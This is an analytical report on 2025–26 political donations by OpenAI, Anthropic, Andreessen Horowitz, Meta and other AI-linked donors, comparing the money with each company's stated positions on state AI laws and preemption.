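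Brockman has given the same explanation for both gifts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, drawing on his WIRED interview, reports that he sees himself as apolitical and was spending more because public opinion was turning against AI. He also tied the gifts to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, which he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures".

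The MAGA Inc. gift looks a lot like access-seeking. The Brockmans gave in September 2025, ten months after Trump had won a second term, and he can't legally be elected president again. That same month, Brockman attended a White House meeting of technology leaders and thanked Trump because "this administration has really embraced AI". The couple also went to several White House dinners that autumn, according to The Information. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that many of MAGA Inc.'s donors stand to benefit from Trump's policies.

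However, a donor who sincerely thought Trump's AI policy was good for the country might have done the same things. MAGA Inc. also planned to help Republicans keep Congress, as Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports, so the money could still affect elections. If Democrats won control of a chamber and Brockman then started giving to their leaders, access would become a more likely explanation for both gifts than support for Trump's policy.

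The gift to Leading the Future is better evidence of a policy preference, because it was one of the first large gifts to a new group that had announced its goals and was taking one side in an ongoing dispute. When the group launched in August 2025, it planned to begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Fortune (2025). Less than a year later, OpenAI held up the laws of the first three states as models.

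### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

OpenAI responded in its June statement that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views". It added that it doesn't direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations. One employee, Shantanu Jain, welcomed the statement because staff could now show it to people working in Congress, which suggests that some people there had assumed the super PAC spoke for OpenAI.

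The statement left out Lehane's part in the super PAC's origins. According to Transformer, he was among several people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its partisan arms and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles also think he picked Josh Vlasto, a veteran Democratic operative who runs the super PAC with the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Lehane was consulted when the PAC was being set up but is not currently involved. Lehane told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way".

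The evidence most awkward for OpenAI comes from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. On 3 May he told Transformer by text message that four entities funded him for the project and "OpenAI is just one of them". When asked later how responsibilities were divided, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, whose super PAC funds his group.

Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make its decisions. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI.

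The claims about money may all be compatible. If Brockman gave to Leading the Future, and Leading the Future paid for Build American AI, Leamer could easily have written "OpenAI" when he meant its president. The Brockmans would then have given Build American AI nothing directly, and OpenAI would have given nothing to anyone. Leamer's remark that the funders have a say is harder to explain away, because it conflicts with the claim that only two people decide. He could have been exaggerating his group's connections, but he had no obvious reason to invent a role for OpenAI.

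Leading the Future's policy change is weaker evidence of influence. In 2025, Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws. By June 2026, Build American AI had endorsed SB 315, but only once the bill had passed and shortly after OpenAI endorsed it. Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act while its Democratic arm was spending millions against Bores, the law's sponsor. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the American Innovators Network, had opposed both laws. If Leading the Future simply did what Andreessen Horowitz wanted, we would expect it to have opposed them too.

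That doesn't mean OpenAI asked for the change. Both organisations may have been reacting to the same public mood, and endorsing a law that legislators have already passed requires little sacrifice. Leading the Future also kept funding candidates who oppose strict AI regulation. Its spending changed much less than the endorsements did, and is the better guide to its aims.

Even if OpenAI wasn't involved in the super PAC, Brockman's gifts could still show what the company's leadership wants. Parekh's *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (2026), citing reporting by The Verge, says he was running OpenAI day to day by August 2026. That month he told the chief revenue officer that her time there was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. His views now matter a great deal to what OpenAI does, but he made the gifts in 2025, when he had less control.

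### The second $25 million

Leading the Future announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February the super PAC told the New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had not arrived by then and did not arrive in the following quarter.

The news broke on 30 September, but Brockman had already told OpenAI's staff in June, in a Slack message sent ten days after the company's statement. He wrote that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and said the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time".

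Staff had been complaining for weeks. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC, and some had also objected to the company's support for SB 3444. The headline of Semafor's account, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), credits them with Brockman's reversal. Guardrails Alliance also said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind, but it is a rival super PAC that had accepted donations from OpenAI employees, so it has an interest in that explanation.

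Brockman's message supports it too, since he mentioned the effect on staff but no disagreement over policy. But the timing doesn't fit perfectly, because the first deadline passed on 31 March, before OpenAI's support for SB 3444 became news and before the May meeting. He may already have been hesitating, or he may just have been late.

Another possibility is that Brockman thought the money was doing more harm than good. Dayen (2026) argues in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that even the industry's richest donors were holding back because their support might hurt candidates more than it helped. By September, about 100 Democratic campaign staffers had signed a letter urging party leaders to refuse Leading the Future's money. This better explains why he didn't change his mind in the autumn than why he made his decision in June, when most of the super PAC's candidates were winning their primaries.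 He had also said in May that he disagreed with some of its spending decisions.

He may have withdrawn for any of these reasons without changing his mind about regulation. Keeping $25 million did him very little harm, apart from some embarrassment and perhaps the loss of the other donors' goodwill. The withdrawal is good evidence that OpenAI's employees can make a political gift uncomfortable for their president, but not that he now agrees with them.

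Altman commented on this a few days later. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026), a report on the conservative site Townhall, summarises him as admitting that AI political spending had failed. "Flopped massively" is the headline's phrase and shouldn't be attributed to Altman. He could think the spending failed and still wish it had worked, so the remark doesn't help show which laws he wants.

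### The verdicts

State laws like SB 315 are the best policy to test because OpenAI has a clear stance on them and the donors were active in the same dispute. The table shows three versions of the test. The first counts only gifts made after OpenAI endorsed SB 315, as the comparison rule requires. The second counts all gifts from 2025–26 and scores each recipient by its declared position. The third also counts all the gifts but scores candidates relative to their rivals.

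| Whose money | After the endorsement | All gifts, by declared position | All gifts, relative to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and its PAC | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Top executives | Silent, except perhaps for Altman's $7,000 | Contradictory | Undetermined |
| Other employees | Undetermined | Consistent | Undetermined |
| Investors (Andreessen Horowitz only) | Undetermined | Contradictory | Undetermined |

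The first column is nearly empty because the Brockmans gave in 2025 and have made no known donations since OpenAI changed its position. Employees and Andreessen Horowitz both gave in 2026, but the published totals don't show how much came after the endorsement, though an analyst could work that out from FEC records. If Altman's gift to Warner was the only one by an executive in that period, the formula might rate OpenAI's executives "consistent" based on just $7,000, which is a good reason to publish the amounts next to the verdicts.

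In the second column, Leading the Future scores −1 because it campaigned in 2025 to override state laws. MAGA Inc., which received half the executives' money, is harder to score. But its score would have to be above +0.5 to change the verdict, and a score that high is hard to defend for a group supporting a president who set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The verdicts in the third column are more cautious. Leading the Future's spending can't be scored because too few of its candidates have known positions on AI. The employees' verdict is also weaker, because about $491,000 of their $602,000 went to Bores or to groups supporting him, and the rival who beat him, Micah Lasher, also supported the RAISE Act. If that money scores zero, agreement can't exceed +0.18, which is below the +0.25 needed for "consistent".

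The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future matched what OpenAI's leaders were saying around that time, when they opposed SB 1047 and later warned of a patchwork of state laws. The company's statements then changed, and its president stopped giving. It would therefore be too strong to say that the money contradicts what the company says. Neither OpenAI nor its leaders have made a costly political gift in support of the new position. Employees have made some, but they don't decide what the company lobbies for.

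### What would settle the disagreement

Build American AI's donor list would show whether OpenAI ever funded the group. The group must keep donors' names in its records but needn't publish them. Leamer could also say which four entities he meant. If one was OpenAI itself, the company's denial was false. If he meant Brockman, the dispute over funding would be mostly about a careless text message.

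A donor list wouldn't settle whether OpenAI influenced the super PAC. Messages between Lehane and the super PAC's two leaders after its launch would be more useful, especially any about Bores, SB 315 or the RAISE Act. If there are none, OpenAI's account of a brief consultation would be much easier to believe. Congress or a court could demand any such messages, or OpenAI could publish them. OpenAI could also extend its June statement to cover every nonprofit and trade association it funds. Yildirim reports that the company is already one of several backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to work with local politicians on data centre standards and prevent moratoriums.

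The best test of OpenAI's new policy position will come when Congress next considers overriding state AI laws. OpenAI could oppose any federal bill weaker than SB 315, even one that would spare it from dealing with several states' rules. If it instead supports a weaker bill that cancels the Illinois audits, its endorsement of SB 315 will look like a means to preemption. Brockman's next large gift will also be informative, because he now knows how Leading the Future spent the first one.

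## Anthropic and the groups it funds

Anthropic, like OpenAI, says its company money doesn't influence elections. But in 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that funds super PACs. Its gifts can be judged by the same steps as OpenAI's, starting with what Anthropic has said.

### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic has not supported every state AI bill. In July 2024 it told California legislators that it would support SB 1047, Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, only if they amended it. Among other things, it wanted to narrow the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then gave tentative support to an amended version in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill.

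Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, days before the legislature passed it. It was slower to support New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025, co-founder Jack Clark said that the company had taken no position and that he worried the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Anthropic welcomed the law in December, after Governor Hochul signed a weaker version.

Anthropic's position on preemption has changed too. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a New York Times article opposing a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, he asked Congress for a national transparency standard instead, and he accepted that it could replace state laws. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action in February, it set a stricter condition for preemption, listing among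 its priorities "opposing preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards".

That condition doesn't name a state law that the federal law must exceed, so Anthropic could later support a fairly weak federal bill and say the bill met the condition.

By July, Anthropic was arguing that transparency rules were no longer enough. It wanted governments to be able to check developers' safety claims, fine developers, and slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. It also said it had supported new transparency laws in several states but didn't name the laws, so the statement can't count as an endorsement of any particular one.

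Coded by the same rules as OpenAI's, the company's record looks like this:

| Date | What Anthropic said or did | Policy | Stance | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Asked legislators to narrow SB 1047 | SB 1047, original version | Against | 2: position on a bill |
| August 2024 | Gave tentative support in a letter to the governor | SB 1047, amended version | For | 1: general approval |
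| September 2025 | Endorsed SB 53 | SB 53 | For | 2: endorsement of a bill |
| December 2025 | Welcomed the signed law | RAISE Act, final version | For | 1: general approval |
| February 2026 | Opposed preemption without stronger federal safeguards | Preemption | Against, with a condition | 1: general statement |
| February and July 2026 | Called for controls on exports of AI chips | Chip export controls | For | 1: general approval |
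| Spring 2026 | Opposed SB 3444, the Illinois bill limiting developers' liability | Liability | For (opposed limits on it) | 2: position on a bill |
| July 2026 | Said developers should submit dangerous models to independent evaluation | Outside audits | For | 1: general approval |

### Who gave what

Most of the gifts below come from Transformer's list, stored in October 2026. The table leaves out the staff-funded AnthroPAC.

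| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million |
| Dario Amodei | Public First super PAC | $1 million |
| Five employees | Public First super PAC | $2.15 million |
| One researcher | Dream NYC, which supported Alex Bores | $790,000 |
| Two employees | Public First's Democratic and Republican arms | $205,000 |
| Employees | Alex Bores (D) | $263,000 |
| Employees | Scott Wiener (D) | $202,000 |
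| Employees | Manny Rutinel (D) | $192,000 |
| Employees | Four other Democrats | $123,000 |
| Tom Brown, a co-founder | Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC | $250,000 |
| Tom Brown | Marsha Blackburn (R), for governor of Tennessee | $5,300 |

The $40 million is a lot of money in politics but very little for Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center put the company's value at close to $1 trillion in September, so giving $40 million is like someone with $1 million giving away $40. The gifts are therefore a weaker signal of the company's preferences than they first appear.

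Amodei's $1 million donation is the clearest evidence of what an Anthropic executive wants from elections, because the super PAC could spend it on candidates. The network's super PACs had already spent $3.48 million by mid-April, so when he gave in May, he could see whom they were supporting.

Mission Local describes Anthropic's workers and executives as "walking in lockstep", in contrast to OpenAI's. That is true of Amodei and the employees it counted, but Brown's largest gift went to a group that supports a Republican majority in the Senate. Apart from gifts to AnthroPAC, Anthropic employees gave about $3.9 million to the recipients on Transformer's list, and five people gave 80% of it. Direct gifts to candidates are a better guide to staff opinion, since 45 employees gave to Bores and 34 to Wiener.

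Most of those direct gifts probably reflect the donors' own convictions. Transformer found that people at AI safety research groups also gave to Bores and Wiener, as did OpenAI employees. It suggests that many of the donors were influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good. Anthropic's spokesperson said that employees "make their own political donations as private citizens", and OpenAI gives much the same answer.

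### The condition on the company's gifts

Anthropic's description of its first gift has changed twice:

| Date | Stated limit on the money | Elections ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February, announcement of the first gift | None | None |
| April, statement to Transformer | Not for influencing "federal elections" | Federal ones |
| 21 July, announcement of the second gift | Neither gift may influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate | All candidate elections, but not ballot measures |

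In its February announcement, Anthropic said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. But it complained that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political organisations and said Public First Action was working to fill the gap. Many readers took this to mean election spending. Birnbaum's Bloomberg report that day, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, described the gift as support for candidates.

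The condition became public two months later, in Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. Neither the company nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier reports. Transformer argues that the confusion probably helped the group, because politicians and other donors thought it had more money for elections than it did. The gift may therefore have affected how candidates behaved, even though the group couldn't spend it on campaigns.

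The contractor ban may also explain the condition. Anthropic was supplying Claude to the Pentagon when it made the first gift, so the ban very probably applied. Like the ban, the April wording covered only federal elections. If Anthropic imposed the condition to keep the gift legal, we can infer little from it about whether the company wanted to fund campaigns.

The difference between the April and July wordings could have affected spending on Blackburn's campaign. On the day Anthropic announced its first gift, Public First Action announced an advertising campaign to support her while she was running for governor, according to Birnbaum. A restriction that covered only federal elections would have allowed the group to spend Anthropic's money on those ads. The July wording may describe the original terms more fully, or Anthropic may have tightened them later. Publishing the gift agreement would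 show which is true.

The word "influence" is also hard to define. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer notes that tax rules don't necessarily treat this as political activity, because the advertisement doesn't tell anyone how to vote. It could still help him win. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's money paid for the advertisement, but a condition that allowed such advertisements would be much weaker than it sounds.

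### Does restricted money free other money?

A nonprofit can obey a donor's restriction on a gift and still spend more on what the restriction forbids, because the gift can free up other money. Suppose a group has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $30 million on education and $30 million on elections. It then receives $20 million restricted to education. If it raises its education budget to $50 million, the gift has no effect on elections. If it keeps that budget at $30 million, the gift pays for $20 million of it and frees the same amount of the other donors' money for elections.

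Public First Action had raised more than $80 million when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, so most of its money had come from other donors (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). In the second quarter of 2026, it gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its Democratic arm, which spent heavily on Bores (Axios). Zhou reported in October that the group had put another $3 million behind Wiener (*AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, 2026).

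These payments don't show that the group broke Anthropic's condition, because the roughly $60 million from other donors could easily have covered both amounts. They also don't show that Anthropic's gift made no difference, since without it the group might have spent more of its other money on education and less on Bores.

A restricted gift can also help by raising the amount that tax law lets a group spend on elections. A 501(c)(4) group can't make election work its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must be less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spent all $80 million, it could put almost $40 million into elections. Without Anthropic's $20 million, the limit would have been almost $30 million. But the group's known election payments were far below either figure, so the higher limit probably made no difference.

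Anthropic says it made both gifts to Public First Action exclusively for the group's "public education and policy mission". Its statement doesn't address how the group could then spend other donors' money. Transformer asked what portion of its contributions the group could spend on elections, and a spokesperson didn't say.

The best evidence would be the group's budgets from before and after February. If its planned spending on education rose by about $20 million after the first gift, Anthropic's money freed very little of the group's other money for elections. If the education budget hardly changed, most of the gift went, in effect, to elections. The group could publish those figures without naming donors.

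### Is Anthropic trying to burden its rivals?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that suit one company or industry. Critics think safety rules would burden Anthropic less than its competitors, especially small ones.

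Anthropic denied this when it announced the February gift. It said that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency laws should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. New York's law exempts smaller developers, so the charge about start-ups is weak there. But the exemption doesn't help larger competitors, some of which may find the rules harder to meet than Anthropic does.

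One way to test the charge is to ask who would pay for each rule:

| Rule | Who would bear most of the cost | What Anthropic did | Which reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Developers without one; Anthropic already had its own | Supported it | Either |
| Enforcement before any harm, in SB 1047 | Large developers, including Anthropic | Asked legislators to narrow it | The critics', weakly |
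| Chip export controls | Chip makers and Chinese developers | Supported them | Either |
| Liability for catastrophic harm, which SB 3444 would have limited | Large developers, including Anthropic | Opposed the limits | Anthropic's, weakly |
| Power to block dangerous models | Developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic | Supported it in general terms | Anthropic's, if it backs a bill |

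The liability bill is useful evidence because Anthropic opposed it even though it would have protected Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But the bill had little chance of passing, so the company may have given up nothing by opposing it. Anthropic's request to narrow SB 1047 is also ambiguous, because a company can sincerely want safety laws and still think a particular enforcement power is a bad idea.

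Support for a government power to block models would be a better test, because Anthropic makes some of the most capable ones, though that depends on the details. Anthropic had already limited the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected cyber defenders, so a government order to do the same would have had little effect on the company. The most convincing evidence would be support for a specific bill requiring something that Anthropic didn't already do and at least one large rival did. None of the positions in the table meets that standard.

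### Partisanship and goodwill

Other critics see Anthropic as an ally of the Democrats. All seven candidates on Transformer's list of recipients are Democrats, although the Public First network also supported Republicans. The list is better evidence for the critics' view than the claim that 99.8% of "Anthropic" donations went to Democrats, which rests mostly on investors' gifts.

Anthropic replies that its policies "aren't partisan", and its choice of Public First Action supports that. Former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded the group (Washington Examiner), and the first campaigns it announced after Anthropic's gift were for two Republicans. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's alignment science team until May, gave $100,000 to each of the network's partisan arms, as a donor who cares about one issue might.

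The employees' direct gifts could reflect either partisanship or views on AI policy, because the main recipients are Democrats known for their AI bills. A race between a Republican who wants AI safeguards and a Democrat who opposes them would help distinguish the two explanations. If employees who had given to Bores supported the Republican in such a race, partisanship would be a poor explanation for their giving.

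A different criticism, with stronger evidence, is that people at Anthropic give to win favour with whoever is in power. In *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, Shultz (2026) found three earlier federal gifts by Tom Brown, all to Democrats, for $35, $250 and $2,900. In April 2026, while Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon, Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, made more than half a dozen maximum-size gifts to Republicans. Shultz found no earlier federal gifts by her.

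Brown has also helped to repair Anthropic's relations with the White House. According to a Wall Street Journal profile that Shultz quotes, the couple said privately that they were allies of the Republican Party and wanted to build relationships in Washington. Their views may have changed, but the timing and their stated aim suggest that their motive is access. That explanation would become more likely if they turn to Democratic committee chairs once Democrats control the House.

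Staff gifts in Massachusetts follow a similar pattern. NewBostonPost's *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic employees gave nearly $10,000 to Ron Mariano, the speaker of the state House, and about $9,000 to Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs the House budget committee. Legislators were then negotiating AI rules that the company supported. Massachusetts caps individual gifts to a candidate at $1,000 a year, so at least nine or so employees must have given to each man that month. This is hard to explain without some coordination, but it doesn't show that the company organised it.

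The Massachusetts gifts also show that donors can seek access to a politician while sincerely believing in the policy they want. Someone who wants an AI safety law has good reason to seek a hearing from the speaker, who has great influence over whether it gets a vote. The gifts suggest how these employees hoped to get the law passed, but they don't show whether the employees wanted it for safety or for Anthropic's benefit.

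Campaign Legal Center objects more broadly that Anthropic and OpenAI are among a few very rich companies and people whose money drowns out everyone else's views on AI. Evidence that Anthropic sincerely wants safety rules doesn't answer this objection, which is about how much influence the company can buy, whatever its aims.

### The verdicts

State AI laws are again the best policy to test, because Anthropic and OpenAI can be compared on the same issue. Anthropic stated its position on preemption on 12 February 2026, so the first column below counts gifts from that date onward. The other two columns count all known gifts from 2025–26.

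Public First Action has fought attempts to override state AI laws, so it scores +1. That score is based on its declared position, as was Leading the Future's −1. Anthropic's $40 million makes up over 99% of the money in the first row and so determines that row's result. AnthroPAC alone would be undetermined until someone scored its 81 recipients.

The executives' giving rates as "consistent" however we score Brown's gift to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group. The fund has no clear position on state AI laws, but even if we scored it −1, agreement would be +0.60, well above the cut-off. Valentine's known gifts in April are too small to change the rating. Other employees gave 97% of their money to recipients known to favour state laws or safety rules.

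The results are much less clear when we compare candidates with their rivals. The Public First super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter and passed $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent most of its money on Bores. His main rival held similar views on AI, so that money scores about zero. If the employees' money for Bores and for groups that mainly backed him also scores zero, their agreement can't exceed +0.16. The same problem left the result for OpenAI's employees undetermined.

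It is unclear whether political gifts from Anthropic's investors reflect the company's policy preferences. Dustin Moskovitz, an investor, made his large gifts in 2024, before Anthropic had stated its position. Amazon and Google also own stakes, but counting their PACs would mostly add gifts the two companies make to gain access to politicians.

| Whose money | Since 12 February 2026 | All gifts, by declared position | All gifts, relative to rivals |
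|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and AnthroPAC | Consistent, because of the $40 million | Consistent, because of the $40 million | Undetermined |
| Top executives | Consistent | Consistent | Undetermined |
| Other employees | Consistent | Consistent | Undetermined |
| Investors | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |

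## Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they support some state AI laws, so gifts to opponents of those laws could contradict what they say. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz openly opposes separate state rules, so its gifts would contradict that position only if they helped people who want such rules. Meta also complains about state rules but says less about what it would accept instead. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia made their largest known gifts to a White House building project, which involves no position on AI.

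### Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Ben Horowitz wrote in 2023 that the firm's partners would back candidates who supported an "optimistic, technology-enabled future" and oppose "misguided" technology regulations, according to Fortune (2024). That pledge is too vague to test, but his co-founder, Marc Andreessen, was more specific in November 2025, when he wrote on X that "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". The Revolving Door Project, citing Bloomberg, reports that the firm helped influence the contents of Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Andreessen's post is a general statement (strength 1), but influencing the order amounts to lobbying (strength 3).

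By May 2026, Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given more than $115 million to federal political groups, according to New York Times figures reported by Latin Times. That made them the largest known donors of the midterms, ahead of George Soros ($102.9 million) and Elon Musk ($85 million). The July count in Citation Needed's *Companies* implies a total of about $94 million. Most of the difference probably comes from gifts to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. Guavy, a financial news site with an AI editorial team, reports that the firm gave Fairshake $47.5 million, about twice what Citation Needed traces to Fairshake from the whole AI industry.

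The firm's main recipients, mostly from the itemised list kept by Follow the Crypto, which runs to the end of March 2026, were:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Fairshake | $47.5 million |
| MAGA Inc. | $6 million |
| Republican party committees and groups working to elect Republicans to Congress | About $3 million |
| The Democratic committee for Senate elections | $188,600 |

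Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* traces $75.1 million of Leading the Future's funds to the AI industry, including $75 million from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. Leading the Future announced in spring 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That total may include unpaid pledges, such as the Brockmans' second $25 million, or money given to the group's nonprofit, so the filings are safer to use.

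According to Citation Needed, Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million on 11 February 2026. By then the super PAC had campaigned for a federal law to override state AI laws and begun its fight against Alex Bores, so the two men knew what they were funding. Greg Brockman had the same information and didn't pay his second instalment. The February gifts are therefore the best evidence of a policy preference from any donor to the network. The network also put money into state politics, including $3 million for a Florida committee in the first quarter.

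The partners' smaller gifts, by contrast, went to House leaders of both parties, including the Republicans Steve Scalise and Tom Emmer and the Democrats Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar, and to Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee. Andreessen, Horowitz and a third partner, Chris Dixon, each gave Emmer's campaign $7,000 within five days in March 2025. These gifts resemble a corporate PAC's, and the matching amounts suggest that the partners followed a common plan. Donors can seek access with one cheque and try to change policy with another, so it makes little sense to assign one motive to all their gifts.

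The comparison rule requires at least half the money to have gone to recipients with a known position. Leading the Future and MAGA Inc. received $56 million of the firm's $115 million, or 49%, so the rule applied literally gives a result of "undetermined". The share falls short only because the firm also gave heavily to Fairshake, which works on cryptocurrency policy. Excluding Fairshake raises the share to 83% and changes the result to "consistent". An analyst who makes this exception should disclose it and apply it to every company.

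Leading the Future's late endorsements of the RAISE Act and SB 315 fit the firm's position less well. As with OpenAI's president, the candidates can't be scored relative to their rivals because the candidates' positions are unknown.

### Meta's super PACs for state elections

Federal records leave out most of Meta's spending on the 2026 elections. Citation Needed credits the company and its staff with $908,800 in federal gifts to 176 recipients. Meta had put about 70 times as much, $65 million, into state-level groups.

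Even the federal figure is probably too high. The tracker lists $33,281 from "Meta" to one congressional campaign, far more than the law allows. This entry and several others total about $90,000 and are for odd amounts such as $14,551.57. They look like refunds for unused Facebook advertising that the software misclassified as gifts.

Meta names four groups through which it supports state candidates who share its policy priorities. All are "527" organisations, tax-exempt groups set up mainly to influence elections. 527s that work on state races report to the Internal Revenue Service or state agencies, not the FEC. The figures below come from tax filings published by ProPublica and from *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting.

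| Group | Whom it supports | Money in | Money out |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | State candidates in both parties | $45 million in September 2025 | $22 million refunded to Meta in July and August 2026 |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | California candidates | $20 million in 2025 | $3 million refunded in August 2026; about $1.2 million spent on the governor's race |
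| Forge the Future Project | Republicans | $2.75 million in early 2026 | $1.36 million spent by the end of March |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats | $2.8 million | $694,332 spent, according to its early filings |

The third column adds up to more than $70 million, but Meta's total was $65 million. The two partisan groups probably got their money from the American Technology Excellence Project, which made two payments of $2 million on 17 February. The refunds then reduced Meta's contribution to $40 million. A company spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" but didn't explain them. Meta may have found too few races worth entering or worried that its support would hurt the candidates it backed.

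In Illinois, state filings show that the committee Making Our Tomorrow received $750,000 on 12 February and spent $561,032 by 9 March, shortly before the state's primary (Follow the Money IL, *Making Our Tomorrow*). That would be about 80% of the group's reported total. The committee's chair was Brian Rice, a Meta vice president. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 that May, so the votes of the sitting legislators Meta had supported would be a good test of its aims.

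In California, Meta and Google both fund another super PAC that works on legislative races, Michigan Public reports. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that technology interests supplied at least 20% of the money given to outside groups active in those races and helped fund five of the ten political committees that spent the most. However, the large donors it names include Uber, whose interests extend well beyond AI, and Chris Larsen, who paid for ads supporting Bores, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how much was spent opposing AI rules.

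### What Meta says it wants

A Meta spokesperson said the American Technology Excellence Project would fight state technology bills that the company considered poorly crafted, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). Quartz reported that Rice complained of a patchwork of inconsistent regulations. Neither of them named a bill, but their statements together are clear enough to code as general opposition to separate state AI laws. Meta contributed its $45 million the day after the announcement.

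Meta's statements on safety are much vaguer. Its political engagement page calls for "smart regulation" and "a shared commitment to innovation and safety", which are consistent with any donation. In September 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which technology companies agreed to a set of AI safeguards. Anastasakos describes the accord as voluntary and based on self-policing, though Trump called it "morally binding".

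Meta signed a safety accord after funding a campaign against AI laws. Both actions are consistent with preferring voluntary safeguards to legal ones, so they don't show that Meta is hypocritical. Its political giving also doesn't show whether voluntary safeguards are good enough.

The money may also have had other aims. The super PAC's announcement covered technology bills in general, and Meta lobbies on children's use of social media, privacy and competition. Anastasakos reports that Meta's groups were most active in states considering AI laws or moratoriums on data centres. All $1.2 million that Meta's California group spent supported Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. Democrats usually win that office, so Meta may mainly have wanted good relations with the next governor.

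There is little doubt that this was a corporate decision, since the money came from the company and Meta says its head of global policy oversees all corporate political activity. Some employees gave to the other side. Transformer's *Meta* lists $201,742 from staff to AI-related recipients, including two $50,000 gifts to Public First's partisan super PACs and nearly $64,000 to Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who all sponsored AI bills. Those gifts make up 81% of the total, but the two $50,000 gifts alone account for about half.

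### The inauguration and the ballroom

Most of the large AI companies also gave to projects connected with Trump that couldn't affect any election. Inaugural gifts appear in public filings, and Claypool compiles them for the group Public Citizen in *Robo-Trump*. Gifts for a new White House ballroom were harder to trace because they went through a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. In October 2026 The Washington Post published a leaked list of the major donors, as Gruber (2026) notes in *Secret Documents Reveal Donors Behind $330 Million for Trump's Ballroom*. *Trump's Suck-Up Ballroom Donors Are Finally Unmasked* (Ewall-Wice, 2026) gives the amounts.

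| Donor | 2025 inauguration | White House ballroom |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 million | $25 million pledged |
| Google | $1 million | $22 million, from a lawsuit settlement |
| Microsoft | $750,000 or $1 million | $10 million |
| Meta | $1 million | $5 million |
| OpenAI | None known from the company; $1 million from Sam Altman | None known |
| Anthropic | $50,000 | None known |

Massoglia and Claypool give different figures for Microsoft's inaugural gift. Claypool's $23 million figure for Google combines its inaugural gift with the $22 million it paid to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from YouTube. Google made that payment to end the case, so it is hardly evidence that the company wanted to support the ballroom.

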